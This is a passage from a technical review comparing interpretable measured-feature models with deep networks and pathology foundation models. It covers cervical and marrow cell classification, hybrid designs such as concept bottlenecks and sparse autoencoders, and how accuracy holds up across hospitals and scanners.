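The network leads the better set of measurements by 3.7 points. With the same kind of classifier, the learned features still lead by 2.8 points, so most of the gap comes from the features. But Plissiti and colleagues did not combine the two sets of measurements. The network used the whole cell, while each model built on measurements used only one part of it, and neither of those models included the nucleus-to-cell ratio, which requires both outlines. A model with all 52 features and the ratio might have closed much of the gap.

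Other choices favoured the measured features. Experts drew the outlines, and outlines drawn by a program would probably have lowered the features' scores. The support vector machine was also flexible, so a readable weighted sum of the features might have scored less than 91.7%.

Features of the cytoplasm scored eight points higher than features of the nucleus, which is surprising because pathologists look at the nucleus first. The five cell types in the collection explain the difference, since some have distinctive cytoplasm. Koilocytes, cells altered by the human papillomavirus, have a large clear space around the nucleus, and dyskeratotic cells have bright orange cytoplasm. The collection tests recognition of cell types more than detection of cancer.

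Later networks have left little room for improvement on SIPaKMeD. *DeepCervix* (2021) combined several networks and reached 99.15% on the five cell types. *Contrast Enhancement or Noise Reduction* (2026) still describes the collection as one of the most frequently used benchmarks for cervical cells. The gap between 99.15% and the original 91.7% is more than seven points, but it compares a 2021 network with half-sets of features from an earlier paper.

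The older Herlev collection, from a Danish hospital, holds 917 cells in seven classes, three normal and four abnormal. Jantzen and Dounias (2006) explain in *Analysis of Pap-smear Image Data* that two technicians examined each cell, that a doctor also examined the difficult ones, and that the hospital discarded any cell on which they disagreed. Each remaining cell has 20 measurements.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPap*, trained a network on everyday photographs and then fine-tuned it on Herlev. It distinguished normal from abnormal cells with 98.3% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for the best earlier result they cite from measured features. On a second collection, of H&E-stained cervical cells, the accuracies were 98.6% and 94.3%. The methods based on measured features had the benefit of outlines supplied with the data. The network needed only a rough centre for each nucleus, though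 Zhang and colleagues took that centre from the same outlines and shifted it at random by up to ten pixels.

The network's lead of 1.5 points on Herlev is about 14 cells, and its size depends on which earlier result is used for comparison. Jantzen and Dounias describe three programs that searched for the best subset of the 20 features, and two of them usually had error rates below 2%, about the same as the network's. If the programs chose subsets using the cells later used for testing, those error rates are too low. Either way, the gap on Herlev is small or close to zero.

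The features the programs picked most often were the nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio and the brightness of the nucleus and of the cytoplasm. Jantzen and Dounias call the reliance on brightness "somewhat unfortunate" because staining varies between hospitals.

Measured features outperformed a deep network in Jeleń and colleagues' study of 428 cells, which they graded as normal, slightly abnormal or highly abnormal. The best classifiers using 27 measurements reached 95.9%. Features from VGG16, a network trained on photographs, reached 85.7% at best, and light fine-tuning raised that to 89.8%.

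This is weak evidence for measured features. Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of 1/49, which suggests a test set of 49 cells. If so, the classifier using measured features got 47 right, the fine-tuned network 44 and the frozen network 42. A three-cell lead over the fine-tuned network cannot be significant by McNemar's test, whichever cells each model got wrong.

The network was also at a disadvantage because Jeleń and colleagues represented each cell by 25,088 numbers, far more than there were cells to learn from. One classifier scored 30.6% on these numbers, although always answering "normal" would have scored about 54%. Linear discriminant analysis, the easiest of the seven classifiers to interpret, scored 89.8% on the measured features, the same as the fine-tuned network.

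### Machines that read whole smears

Tests on cropped cells leave out the main task of screening, which is to find a few abnormal cells among thousands. Two commercial machines, FocalPoint and the ThinPrep Imaging System, have long helped with that search by measuring properties of the cells and directing a human reader to the most suspicious parts of the slide.

MAVARIC, a randomised trial in England published in 2011, compared this assisted reading with ordinary reading by eye in more than 73,000 women. Assisted reading was 8% less sensitive, in relative terms, to moderate or severe precancer, and very slightly more specific. The lower sensitivity reflects the machine and the reader together, since a reader directed to a few parts of a slide can miss an abnormal cell elsewhere. MAVARIC didn't test a deep network, so it doesn't show that learned features would have improved sensitivity.

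Newer machines use deep networks. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Hologic's Genius system, in which a network selects cells from a scanned slide and shows them to the reader. The difference between MAVARIC's result and the results of such systems doesn't measure the accuracy cost of interpretable models, because the scanners, readers and patients changed along with the software.

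Published research has moved the same way, but more slowly than one might expect. *Automated analysis of digital medical images in cervical cancer screening* (Ledwaba, Saidu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 30 cytology studies from searches that ended in 2022. Fifteen used deep learning, and 14 used older methods that depend on chosen features. The deep networks more often had the higher scores, but each study used its own images and reference diagnosis, so the pattern is only a hint about how the two methods would compare on the same slides.

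### Foundation models for loose cells

Self-supervised networks trained on loose cells now perform best on several collections. Ivezić, Redekop and colleagues (2025) trained one such network, *CytoFM*, on about 1.4 million patches of breast, cervical and thyroid cells. They compared it with UNI, which was trained on tissue sections, and with a network of the same design as CytoFM trained only on photographs.

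| Accuracy | Breast aspirates, benign or malignant | Cervical cells, MLBC collection | Cervical cells, HiCervix collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CytoFM | 90.8% | 93.0% | 84.4% |
| UNI (tissue) | 92.7% | 89.5% | 80.0% |
| Photographs only | 94.6% | 87.9% | 80.3% |

CytoFM was best on cervical cells and worst on breast cells, possibly because its training included at most 112 breast images. The breast result is also uncertain because each test used only about 20 images, although Ivezić and colleagues averaged over 100 random splits. UNI did no better than the photograph network on two of the three tasks. A model that performs well on tissue may therefore be a weak baseline for measured features on loose cells, which have little tissue structure for it to use.

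On the breast aspirates, the photograph network had an AUC of 0.991. The weighted sum of Wisconsin measurements had an AUC of 0.994, but on different patients, so the two figures can't be compared directly. They do suggest that clear-cut breast samples are easy for either method, so such samples are unlikely to reveal a loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model.

Bone marrow cells are harder to classify because there are many types, which develop into one another. In *CytoDINO*, Muminov and Pham (2025) used 171,373 marrow cells in 21 classes to compare their network of the same name with several others. One of these was DinoBloom, a family of networks trained on about 380,000 images of blood and marrow cells. The scores are F1 scores weighted by class size.

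| Network | Main training images | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | tissue sections | 73.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G | photographs and other general images | 73.5% |
| DinoBloom-G (largest) | blood and marrow cells | 84.9% |
| DinoBloom-S (smallest) | blood and marrow cells | 85.7% |
| CytoDINO | general images, then adapted to these marrow cells | 88.2% |

Training on the right kind of cell mattered far more than size, and the network trained on tissue again did no better than a general one. Part of CytoDINO's lead comes from fine-tuning its network with low-rank adaptation, while the other networks stayed frozen and only a linear probe was trained on their outputs. Muminov and Pham describe splitting the cells at random within each class and do not mention keeping each patient's cells in the same split, so the scores may be too high.

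CytoDINO, the best network, recognised 85.8% of the 2,394 blasts in the test set and misclassified the other 340 or so. Blasts are immature cells, and an excess of them signals acute leukaemia. The network most often confused neighbouring stages of the same cell lineage, where a pathologist might also hesitate.

Neither *CytoFM* nor *CytoDINO* includes a model based on measured features, which would be the most important comparison. The closest available comparisons come from other kinds of microscopy. *Label‐Free Leukemia Monitoring by Computer Vision* compared a linear model of measured features with a ResNet50 on images of white blood cells only 48 pixels wide. The linear model was about 4% to 15% less accurate, though the researchers concede that other algorithms or more tuning might have narrowed the difference. The cells were also unstained, so they lacked the dark chromatin and coloured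 cytoplasm that many measurements rely on.

*MorphoFeatures for unsupervised exploration of cell types, tissues, and organs* is a closer comparison for a self-supervised network. It sorted the cells of a small animal, imaged by electron microscope, into broad types. Accuracy was 94% with 140 measured features and 96% with features learned without labels, and the mistakes were mostly similar. The loss of accuracy is small, but muscle and nerve cells are easier to tell apart than blasts and similar healthy cells.

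### Missed cells or false alarms

A positive gap in this table means that the network scored higher.

| Cells and source | Measured features | Network | Gap in points | Run by one team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical, five types, Plissiti and colleagues | 91.7% | 95.4% | +3.7 | yes |
| Cervical, Herlev, Zhang and colleagues | 96.8% | 98.3% | +1.5 | no |
| Cervical, H&E-stained, Zhang and colleagues | 94.3% | 98.6% | +4.3 | no |
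| Cervical, three grades, Jeleń and colleagues | 95.9% | 89.8% | −6.1 | yes |
| Leukaemia, unstained, *Label‐Free Leukemia Monitoring by Computer Vision* | not stated | not stated | about +4 to +15 | yes |

Most of these studies emphasise accuracy, which does not separate missed disease from false alarms. The exception is Herlev, for which Zhang and colleagues write that their network improved on earlier methods "especially" in specificity. Its specificity reached 98.3%, or about four false alarms among 242 normal cells.

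Jantzen and Dounias's simplest program uses measured features to assign each cell to the class with the nearest average, counting distance in standard deviations. When its seven classes are merged into normal and abnormal, it has a sensitivity of about 97% but a specificity of only 85%. It misclassified 35% of columnar cells as abnormal, and these errors made up almost all of its false alarms. Columnar cells are the normal cells with a high nucleus-to-cell ratio, and their nuclei can be as large as those of severely abnormal cells. A pathologist recognises them by other signs, such as their tall shape, and a network can learn to do the same from the pixels.

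The 85% probably understates how well this program would do on a real smear. Columnar cells make up 40% of the normal cells in Herlev, a far larger share than on most slides. The figure also comes from a crude classifier, and the better ones made far fewer errors in total.

Specificity per cell matters a great deal in screening because one slide holds thousands of normal cells. If a healthy woman's slide holds 5,000, a program that correctly classifies 98.3% of normal cells would still raise 85 false alarms. A three-point lead on cropped cells could therefore make a large difference to a reader who has to check every alarm, but it could make none if the program ranks the cells and shows the reader only the few dozen most suspicious.

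## Models that combine measured and learned features

A model can use both measured and learned features, so a hospital may not have to choose between an interpretable model and an accurate one. The simplest design joins the cell measurements to a deep network's embedding and gives the combined features to a classifier. Other designs keep the deep network but make it first compute a list of quantities that a person can name, then base its decision on them.

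### Joining measurements to an embedding

In *Interpretable Tissue Architecture Complements Pathology Foundation Models* (November 2026), Shahid and AlGhamdi compute 139 descriptors for each patch of tissue. HoVer-Net first outlines the nuclei and labels each one as tumour, inflammatory, connective, dead or non-cancerous epithelial. Their method then links nearby nuclei and finds "communities", groups with more links among themselves than to other nuclei.

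| Group of descriptors | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cell composition | 5 | share of nuclei labelled tumour |
| Shape of all nuclei | 30 | mean area |
| Shape by cell type | 50 | mean area of tumour nuclei |
| Links between nuclei | 7 | average number of links per nucleus |
| Communities | 17 | average size |
| Tumour communities | 8 | number that contain only tumour nuclei |
| Centrality | 4 | how few links separate a nucleus from the others |
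| Spectral measures | 3 | a value that is zero if the links leave the patch in separate pieces |
| Links by cell type | 15 | links between tumour and inflammatory nuclei |

Shahid and AlGhamdi used these descriptors to predict whether the breast tumours of 1,058 patients had oestrogen and progesterone receptors. They also classified 691 images of lung tissue from 45 patients. For comparison, they used CTransPath, a foundation model whose embedding has 768 numbers. The same kind of attention network pooled the patches in every test below, so even the model that uses only measurements is not a formula a person can follow. The scores below are AUCs.

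| Task | Measured alone | CTransPath alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor, breast | 0.842 | 0.904 | 0.908 |
| Progesterone receptor, breast | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.830 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma or normal | 0.981 | 0.856 | 0.923 |
| Lung squamous carcinoma or normal | 0.990 | 0.943 | 0.968 |
| Adenocarcinoma or squamous carcinoma | 0.716 | 0.714 | 0.797 |
| All three lung classes | 0.847 | 0.813 | 0.844 |

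On breast tissue, combining measured and learned features gives slightly higher accuracy than the deep network alone. The gap between measured features and the network again depends on which network is used. PLIP, a foundation model trained on images with text, scored 0.854 and 0.790 alone on the two receptors, only about 0.01 higher than the measured features on each.

On lung tissue, models using only the measurements distinguished cancer from normal better than the joined models did. This may be partly because the joined models used only four of the nine groups of measurements for adenocarcinoma and seven for squamous carcinoma. The 768 extra inputs may also have been too many for 45 patients. The scores were probably high because HoVer-Net, trained on other people's annotations, had already labelled each nucleus as tumour or not, so the share of "tumour" nuclei is nearly enough to tell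 cancer from normal. Those labels don't distinguish one cancer from another, and the measurements alone scored only 0.716 on that task.

The gains from combining measured features with learned ones are less certain than they appear in the table. For each network, Shahid and AlGhamdi tried all 511 combinations of the nine groups of measured features and reported the best score, using the same folds to choose the combination and to score it. For oestrogen receptor, the best measured-only combination scored 0.019 higher than all nine groups together. Adding the best combination to CTransPath improved the same prediction by 0.001 to 0.018 across four pooling networks, so selection alone might account for those gains. The gains for progesterone receptor, 0.013 to 0.033, are harder to explain this way. But ALR-Mamba, one of the four pooling networks, has a published score of 0.850 for that receptor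 with CTransPath alone, which is higher than the score of any combined model in the study.

Shahid and AlGhamdi acknowledge the selection problem and the small lung collection, and they ran no paired statistical tests. CTransPath and PLIP are older than UNI2, and measurements might add less to a stronger embedding. Hernandez and colleagues found that measurements added nothing to a foundation model's embedding of breast lesions.

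### What joining does to readability

Combining measured features with a deep network's embedding makes the decision opaque again. Suppose a weighted sum uses both kinds of feature, and for one patient the measured terms add up to +1.2 and the embedding's terms to −2.0. The total is −0.8, which gives a probability of 31%. A pathologist can check the +1.2, but the embedding's terms, which can't be interpreted, determined the result. In the models that Shahid and AlGhamdi tested, an attention network mixes the two kinds of feature before the decision, so a reader can't even separate the two totals.

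The measurements are still useful for describing the tumours. Transitivity, for example, is the chance that two nuclei linked to the same third nucleus are also linked to each other. It was higher in tumours with oestrogen receptors, with a rank-biserial correlation of magnitude 0.59, which is equivalent to an AUC of (1 + 0.59)/2, or about 0.80. Transitivity alone, averaged over a patient's patches, therefore comes fairly close to the AUC of 0.842 for the best set of measured features. Pathologists don't estimate transitivity, and its value depends on how far apart two linked nuclei may be, but anyone can recompute it. A hospital could also run a measured-feature model beside the combined one and have a pathologist review the cases on which they disagree.

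Ignatov, Yates and Boeva, in *Histopathological Image Classification with Cell Morphology Aware Deep Neural Networks*, combined the two kinds of information earlier. One network maps the nuclei and cell types, and a second network receives these maps and the image. Together they classified 32 cancer types with over 82% accuracy, more than four percentage points above earlier methods. A pathologist can inspect the maps but can't tell how the second network uses them, or whether it relies mostly on the image.

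### A network that searches and a sum that decides

Kapse, Pati and colleagues (2023), in *SI-MIL*, let a deep network find the relevant tissue but base the diagnosis on measurements:

1. A network embeds every patch of the slide and gives it an attention weight.
2. The program keeps the 20 patches with the highest weights and measures their nuclei.
3. A small second network gives each measured feature an importance between 0 and 1 for this slide.
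4. A weighted sum of the measurements gives the diagnosis.

The score, before conversion to a probability, is

Σ_i Σ_j w_j β_j M_ij + b,

where M_ij is feature j in patch i, w_j is a fixed weight, β_j is the importance of the feature on this slide and b is a constant. Kapse and colleagues train all the parts together, so the network learns to pick patches where the measurements are informative. They compared SI-MIL with a small network trained on the slides by self-supervision, and with a readable model that used only the measurements. Scores are AUCs.

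| Task | Measured alone | Deep network | SI-MIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of lung cancer | 0.837 | 0.957 | 0.941 |
| Two types of breast cancer | 0.914 | 0.974 | 0.968 |
| Bowel cancer with few or many mutations | 0.720 | 0.897 | 0.910 |

SI-MIL closed 87% of the gap for lung, 90% for breast and all of it for bowel. Kapse and colleagues also tested a simpler version, in which they trained the deep network first and then fitted the sum separately on the patches it selected. This version reached 0.932 for lung, so most of the improvement there came from selecting the right patches. It reached only 0.924 for breast, where joint training mattered more.

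The sum is harder to interpret than it looks because the weight β_j changes from slide to slide. An opaque network sets it, so nuclear area may count fully for one patient and hardly at all for another. A pathologist can check the outlines, the measurements and the arithmetic, but not the choice of patches or the importance of each feature. One pathologist rated the ten most influential features on each of 20 breast slides and judged 45% highly relevant to the diagnosis, 28% moderately relevant and 27% not relevant.

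### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck replaces measurements with named findings, which need not be easy to measure:

1. People choose the findings ("concepts"), such as necrosis or invasion of a vein, and label the training cases for each one.
2. A deep network learns to predict every concept from the image.
3. A second model, often a weighted sum, makes the diagnosis from the concept scores alone.

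A pathologist who sees that the network has wrongly reported necrosis can correct that score and recalculate the diagnosis. Innani and colleagues describe the labelling effort needed to make this possible as a drawback.

*Evaluating Foundation Models with Pathological Concept Learning for Kidney Cancer* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to predicting survival in 775 patients. The researchers took 30 concepts from staging guidelines and pathology reports, using GPT-3.5 to read the reports. Networks built on four foundation models predicted the concepts, and a Cox model, which computes risk as a weighted sum, predicted survival from the concepts. The C-index in the table is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the patient with the higher predicted risk died sooner.

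| Foundation model | Direct prediction | Prediction from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| HIPT | 0.672 | 0.678 |
| UNI | 0.682 | 0.714 |
| CONCH | 0.702 | 0.725 |
| CHIEF | 0.679 | 0.715 |

The concept models scored higher in every row, although most of the differences are no larger than the variation between test folds. There is no sign that using concepts lowered accuracy, even though the networks identified many of the concepts poorly. With CONCH, the average AUC over the 30 concepts was only 0.642. Some concepts, such as clear surgical margins, may not be visible on the available slides. Yet CONCH's uncertain concept scores predicted survival better than the concept labels themselves, which reached 0.707.

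### When concept scores carry hidden information

Gao and colleagues suggest that the scores may retain information from the image that yes-or-no labels lack. This is called leakage, and it undermines the main reason to use a concept bottleneck.

Suppose half of all tumours with necrosis are aggressive, and a network gives the aggressive ones a necrosis score of 0.9 and the others 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network identifies necrosis correctly every time, but a second model that makes the diagnosis from these scores can also use them to distinguish aggressive tumours from the others. A pathologist would see a large weight on "necrosis" and wrongly conclude that necrosis decided the case. Correcting a score to 1 could also change the diagnosis for reasons unrelated to necrosis.

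*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is the uncertainty about the diagnosis y, c is the set of yes-or-no concepts, and ĉ is the set of graded scores. Among the necrotic tumours in the example, the uncertainty is one bit given c and zero once the scores are known, so the leakage is one bit.

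*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage using artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the answer. A bottleneck with graded scores was still highly accurate, which only leakage can explain. When the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as expected. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage in which researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images. They found strong leakage in a "label-free" bottleneck, which needs no hand-labelled concepts, but none in their own model.

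Preventing leakage can greatly reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) tests models trained to identify bird species from 22 named features. A model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A second model, which could also use 500 unnamed numbers, was right 73.3% of the time and recognised the named features almost equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such leakage can be benign. The second model was also trained to predict well when its concept scores were replaced by the true values, and it still responded properly when a person corrected a concept. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the model without leakage, about the same overlap as between two models without leakage.

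This is a good argument that a leaky model can still use its named concepts sensibly, but it doesn't let anyone check the model's decisions. On at least a quarter of the birds, the unnamed numbers made the leaky model right where the other was wrong. Many small terms can also outweigh the five largest. A hospital would be accepting an opaque model with a partial explanation. Pathology developers face the same choice. *ConceptM³oE* (2026) lets information bypass the concepts because a fixed list may cover only part of the visual evidence.

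Gao and colleagues did not train their concept scores on survival, so any leakage in the kidney models would be accidental. Some of the advantage over the labels may also come from GPT-3.5 misreading the reports. Rounding the predicted scores and refitting the survival model would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A concept bottleneck needs names before training. A sparse autoencoder starts from a finished embedding, rewrites it as a combination of many possible parts, and leaves the naming until afterwards. It has two steps:

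h = ReLU(W_e(z − b_d) + b_e)

ẑ = W_d h + b_d

Here z is the embedding, h lists how active each part is, and ẑ is the embedding rebuilt from the parts. The W's and b's are learned, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimises

‖ẑ − z‖² + λ Σ h_k,

so the program must rebuild the embedding accurately while keeping total activity low.

The second term is a penalty that favours using few parts. For example, an embedding might consist of two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and three parts might point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The program could rebuild the embedding from the first two parts with activities of 1.2 and 1.6, a total of 2.8. The third part can do it alone with an activity of 2.0, so the penalty favours that solution because its total is lower. If the third part is active mainly in patches with crowded nuclei, a person who looks at those patches can name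 it.

In *EXPOSE* (August 2026), Witte, Lennartz and colleagues rewrote embeddings of 768 numbers as 3,840 parts. They used 24,588 images of prostate cancer tissue to predict relapse within five years of surgery. They gave a linear classifier either the embeddings or the parts, averaged over each image, and measured its performance by AUC. They also removed parts that helped to identify the scanner, which left 340 parts in the most drastic version.

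| Input to the classifier | Two familiar scanners | Four unfamiliar preparations or samples |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, 768 numbers | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 parts | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 340 parts | 0.692 | 0.622 |

Rewriting the embedding reduced accuracy by almost nothing. The small gain on familiar scanners may be unrelated to readability, because the classifier also received five times as many inputs, and ReLU had removed negative values before averaging.

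It is less clear how much readability EXPOSE adds. Witte and colleagues display the patches that most strongly activate a few influential parts. These patches seem to show coherent tissue structures, but the researchers leave a rigorous evaluation by pathologists to future work. Even 340 named parts would be far too many for a person to weigh mentally, and naming them would not explain how the original network computed them.

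Shorter lists of features lose more performance. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) kept ten learned features for each task, few enough for a doctor to read in full, and recovered at most 87.8% of the embedding's performance. They studied medical images in general rather than pathology slides.

### Learned concepts that add up exactly

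*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, November 2026) tries to avoid this loss by grouping the parts instead of discarding them. It starts from DINOv3, a frozen network trained on general images. At each of the network's 12 layers, 12 units compete for regions of the image, which gives 144 learned concepts. Each concept adds evidence for one or more diagnoses. The program sorts the concepts into four to six axes, each running between two opposite poles, such as immature and mature cells. The axes' contributions, plus a constant for each diagnosis, add up exactly to the model's scores, so grouping the concepts does not change any diagnosis.

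The scores are balanced accuracies, except for chest X-rays, where the score is AUC. The last column gives the range of leading published results from specialised models, which were tested under varying conditions.

| Task | Linear probe on DINOv3 | DDxBasis | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, 8 types | 96.6% | 99.4% | 98.9% to 99.0% |
| Bone marrow cells, 21 types | 59.4% | 80.6% | 71.4% to 75.7% |
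| Unstained white blood cells, 5 types | 62.5% | 78.6% | none given |
| Skin lesions, 7 types | 71.1% | 86.1% | 85.3% to 87.5% |
| Chest X-rays, 14 findings | 0.752 | 0.813 | 0.823 to 0.844 |

DDxBasis loses accuracy only on chest X-rays, by one to three points. Its large lead over the linear probe comes only partly from using more of the network. The probe uses just the last layer, and combining linear probes from all 12 layers raised the bone marrow score to 69.8%, closing about half the gap. The rest depends on how the concept units process each layer, as they scored 74.7% even with a single layer.

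The bone marrow results also show a drawback of choosing concept names first. A label-free concept bottleneck scored only 50.6%, and the model that supplied its concept scores could recognise just four of 30 terms for the appearance of cells. DDxBasis can use a visual pattern without recognising a term for it.

On blood cells, one of its axes placed five stages of maturation in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.87), although the training labels had merged them into two classes. In another test, Huang and colleagues drew a green dot on most of the melanoma images used for training, and the model learned to rely on it. Removing the axis that carried most of the dot's influence raised accuracy from 58.1% to 78.0% on images where the dot pointed to the wrong diagnosis.

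But the exact sum explains only the last step. A pathologist can see that the maturation axis contributed most to a diagnosis, but can't independently measure a cell's position on it. A vision–language model suggests names for each axis's poles after training, but some axes don't match a known term, and no blinded clinicians have checked the names.

### Accuracy kept and readability lost

The table compares each design with an opaque model from the same paper, except for DDxBasis, which it compares with the specialised models. A positive change means the combined design scored higher.

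| Design | Change in score | What a pathologist can check | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined features, breast receptors | AUC +0.004 and +0.015 | The measurements | How they combine with the embedding |
| SI-MIL | AUC −0.016, −0.006 and +0.013 | Outlines, measurements and the final sum | Choice of patches; importance of each feature |
| Concept bottleneck, kidney | C-index +0.006 to +0.036 | Visible concepts and their weights | How the network scores them; any leakage |
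| Sparse autoencoder, EXPOSE | AUC +0.009 on familiar scanners, −0.005 elsewhere | Patches that activate each part | The meaning of most parts |
| DDxBasis | From about 5 points higher to 3 lower | How the axes add up | The meaning of each axis |

Only the studies of joined features and SI-MIL also tested measured features alone, so only they show how much of the original gap a combination closes. Joining the features closed the whole gap for the breast receptors, but the decision was no longer readable. SI-MIL closed nearly all of the gap and kept more that a pathologist can check, so it is the better compromise on this evidence. However, it was compared with a small network. Kapse and colleagues left tests with other deep features to future work, and a current foundation model could reopen the gap.

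## Whether the gap survives at another hospital

Most of the accuracy gaps measured so far come from models tested on slides similar to their training slides. A hospital that adopts a model will run it on its own slides, with its own stain, scanner and patients. If a deep network loses more accuracy from that change than a model built on measured features does, the network's lead will shrink or disappear.

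### What changes between hospitals

Stain varies even within one laboratory. In an experiment described in the review *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging*, Gray and colleagues stained the same tissue repeatedly. The ratio of haematoxylin to eosin differed by 0.47% on average between slides from the same day and by 8.32% between slides from different days. *Whole slide imaging (WSI) scanner differences influence optical and computed properties* compared three scanners on the same 192 prostate slides, and the average red, green and blue values all differed between scanners. Patients also differ between hospitals, since a referral centre sees more advanced cancers than a local hospital.

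An unfamiliar scanner alone can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested networks trained to find dividing cells in breast cancer. The average F1 score was 0.683 when training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when they came from different ones. These were ordinary networks that predated pathology foundation models.

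### How a network learns the hospital instead of the disease

A network can also base its predictions on differences between hospitals. Training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to disease, and relying on such unrelated patterns is called shortcut learning. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues, 2026) lists known examples, such as rulers and surgical markings in photographs of skin lesions.

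Suppose a network trains on slides from two hospitals. Cancer appears in 80% of hospital A's slides and 20% of hospital B's. The hospitals' scanners tint the slides differently, so the network can identify the hospital from the tint. The nuclei are clear in 60% of the slides, and a model that uses them is right 95% of the time on those slides. In the other 40%, the nuclei are unclear, and the same model is right 60% of the time. Guessing from the hospital is right 80% of the time on the unclear slides, so the network learns to use the tint there and the nuclei elsewhere.

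The network then goes to hospital C, where half the slides show cancer and the scanner's tint resembles A's.

| Slides diagnosed correctly | Nuclei only, any hospital | Nuclei and tint, hospitals A and B | Nuclei and tint, hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 clear | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 40 doubtful | 24 | 32 | 20 |
| All 100 | 81 | 89 | 77 |

The network's eight-point lead becomes a four-point deficit at C. The network classifies every doubtful slide there as cancer, so its sensitivity is 97% but its specificity is 57%. If C's scanner resembled B's, the two figures would swap and the network would miss 43% of the cancers. Testing on held-back slides from A and B would not reveal this problem, because the shortcut works on those slides.

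### The hospital in the embedding

Foundation models record enough about a slide's origin to make such shortcuts possible. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, embedded 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five centres with ten models. They found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch and calculated a robustness index:

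R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre.

If 30 of a patch's neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2 scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A logistic regression on UNI2's embeddings predicted the centre correctly for 96.0% of patches and the cancer type for 75.4%.

The hospital also influenced the errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, de Jong and colleagues checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. A fifth would have come from the same centre as the patch by chance, but for Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

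A classifier trained on the embeddings could still learn to ignore the hospital. Henriksen and colleagues tested this on 2,875 patients with bowel cancer. Each patient had one slide prepared and scanned in Britain and another, from the same tumour, stained in Norway and scanned on five machines. The researchers trained models on other patients to predict the outcome, then compared the predictions for each patient's scans. Any two scans received the same prediction 90% to 93% of the time with six of the eight foundation models, 86% with Phikon-v2 and about 80% with Hibou-L. Differences between the British and Norwegian sections may explain some of the disagreement, but not disagreement among the five Norwegian scans, which show the same tissue.

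Other tests are more reassuring. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compared the grades that models gave the same prostate slides when scanned on three different scanners. Agreement between scanners, measured by average weighted kappa, was 0.905 for UNI, 0.929 for Virchow2 and 0.956 for a network trained specifically for the task, and most disagreements were by one grade. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, found UNI2, Virchow and TITAN fairly robust, especially after training that included a few slides with varied stains. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* reports that a commercial network that predicts a genetic trait of bowel cancer had an AUC of 0.88 on each of two scanners.

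Equal AUCs don't rule out a clinical problem, though. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.1, the ranking of patients stays the same, so the AUC does too. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the program now misses every cancer that used to score between 0.5 and 0.6. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) cites evidence of this on rescanned slides, where AUC was largely stable while the probabilities shifted.

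The choice of network matters here as well. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve foundation models with ResNets, the older design that did no better than measured features on thyroid tumours and lymphomas. The foundation models were consistently more robust, but they too lost accuracy when the test images were made less similar to the training images. Medium-sized models such as UNI2 were as robust as larger ones.

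### What mitigation recovers

Correcting the colours helps only a little. Mishra and Lotter found that it reduced how much embeddings depended on the slide by 5.5% to 20.5% across models.

Henriksen and colleagues instead left the foundation model unchanged and changed how the final classifier learns. They trained the classifier on slides scanned by two or more machines and added two penalties, one for differences between scanners in the internal representation of the same spot of tissue and one for differences in the slide's final score. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, adjusted the foundation models themselves. Their robustness index comes from the PathoROB benchmark and isn't comparable with de Jong and colleagues' figures.

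| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for a patient's slides, Virchow2 (Henriksen and colleagues) | 83% | 97% |
| AUC for spread to lymph nodes, Virchow2 (Henriksen and colleagues) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Robustness index, average of ten models (Filiot and colleagues) | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Average score on 63 slide-level tasks, ten models (Filiot and colleagues) | 54.9 | 56.6 |

Virchow2 had the largest gain in AUC of the eight models in Henriksen and colleagues' study. For predicting survival, the same method improved consistency, with similar or slightly better accuracy. Too heavy a penalty made the predictions more consistent but less accurate. The method also needs a collection of slides scanned several times.

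Filiot and colleagues tested the adjustment on lymph node slides from five Dutch centres. Before the adjustment, Phikon-v2's embeddings formed clusters that partly matched the centres and had no relation to whether a patch contained cancer. Afterwards, the clusters mostly matched cancer and no longer matched the centres, even though the adjustment had used no slides from those centres. The average gain on diagnostic and other slide-level tasks was only 1.7 points, so a large improvement in how the embeddings cluster may bring only a small one in accuracy.

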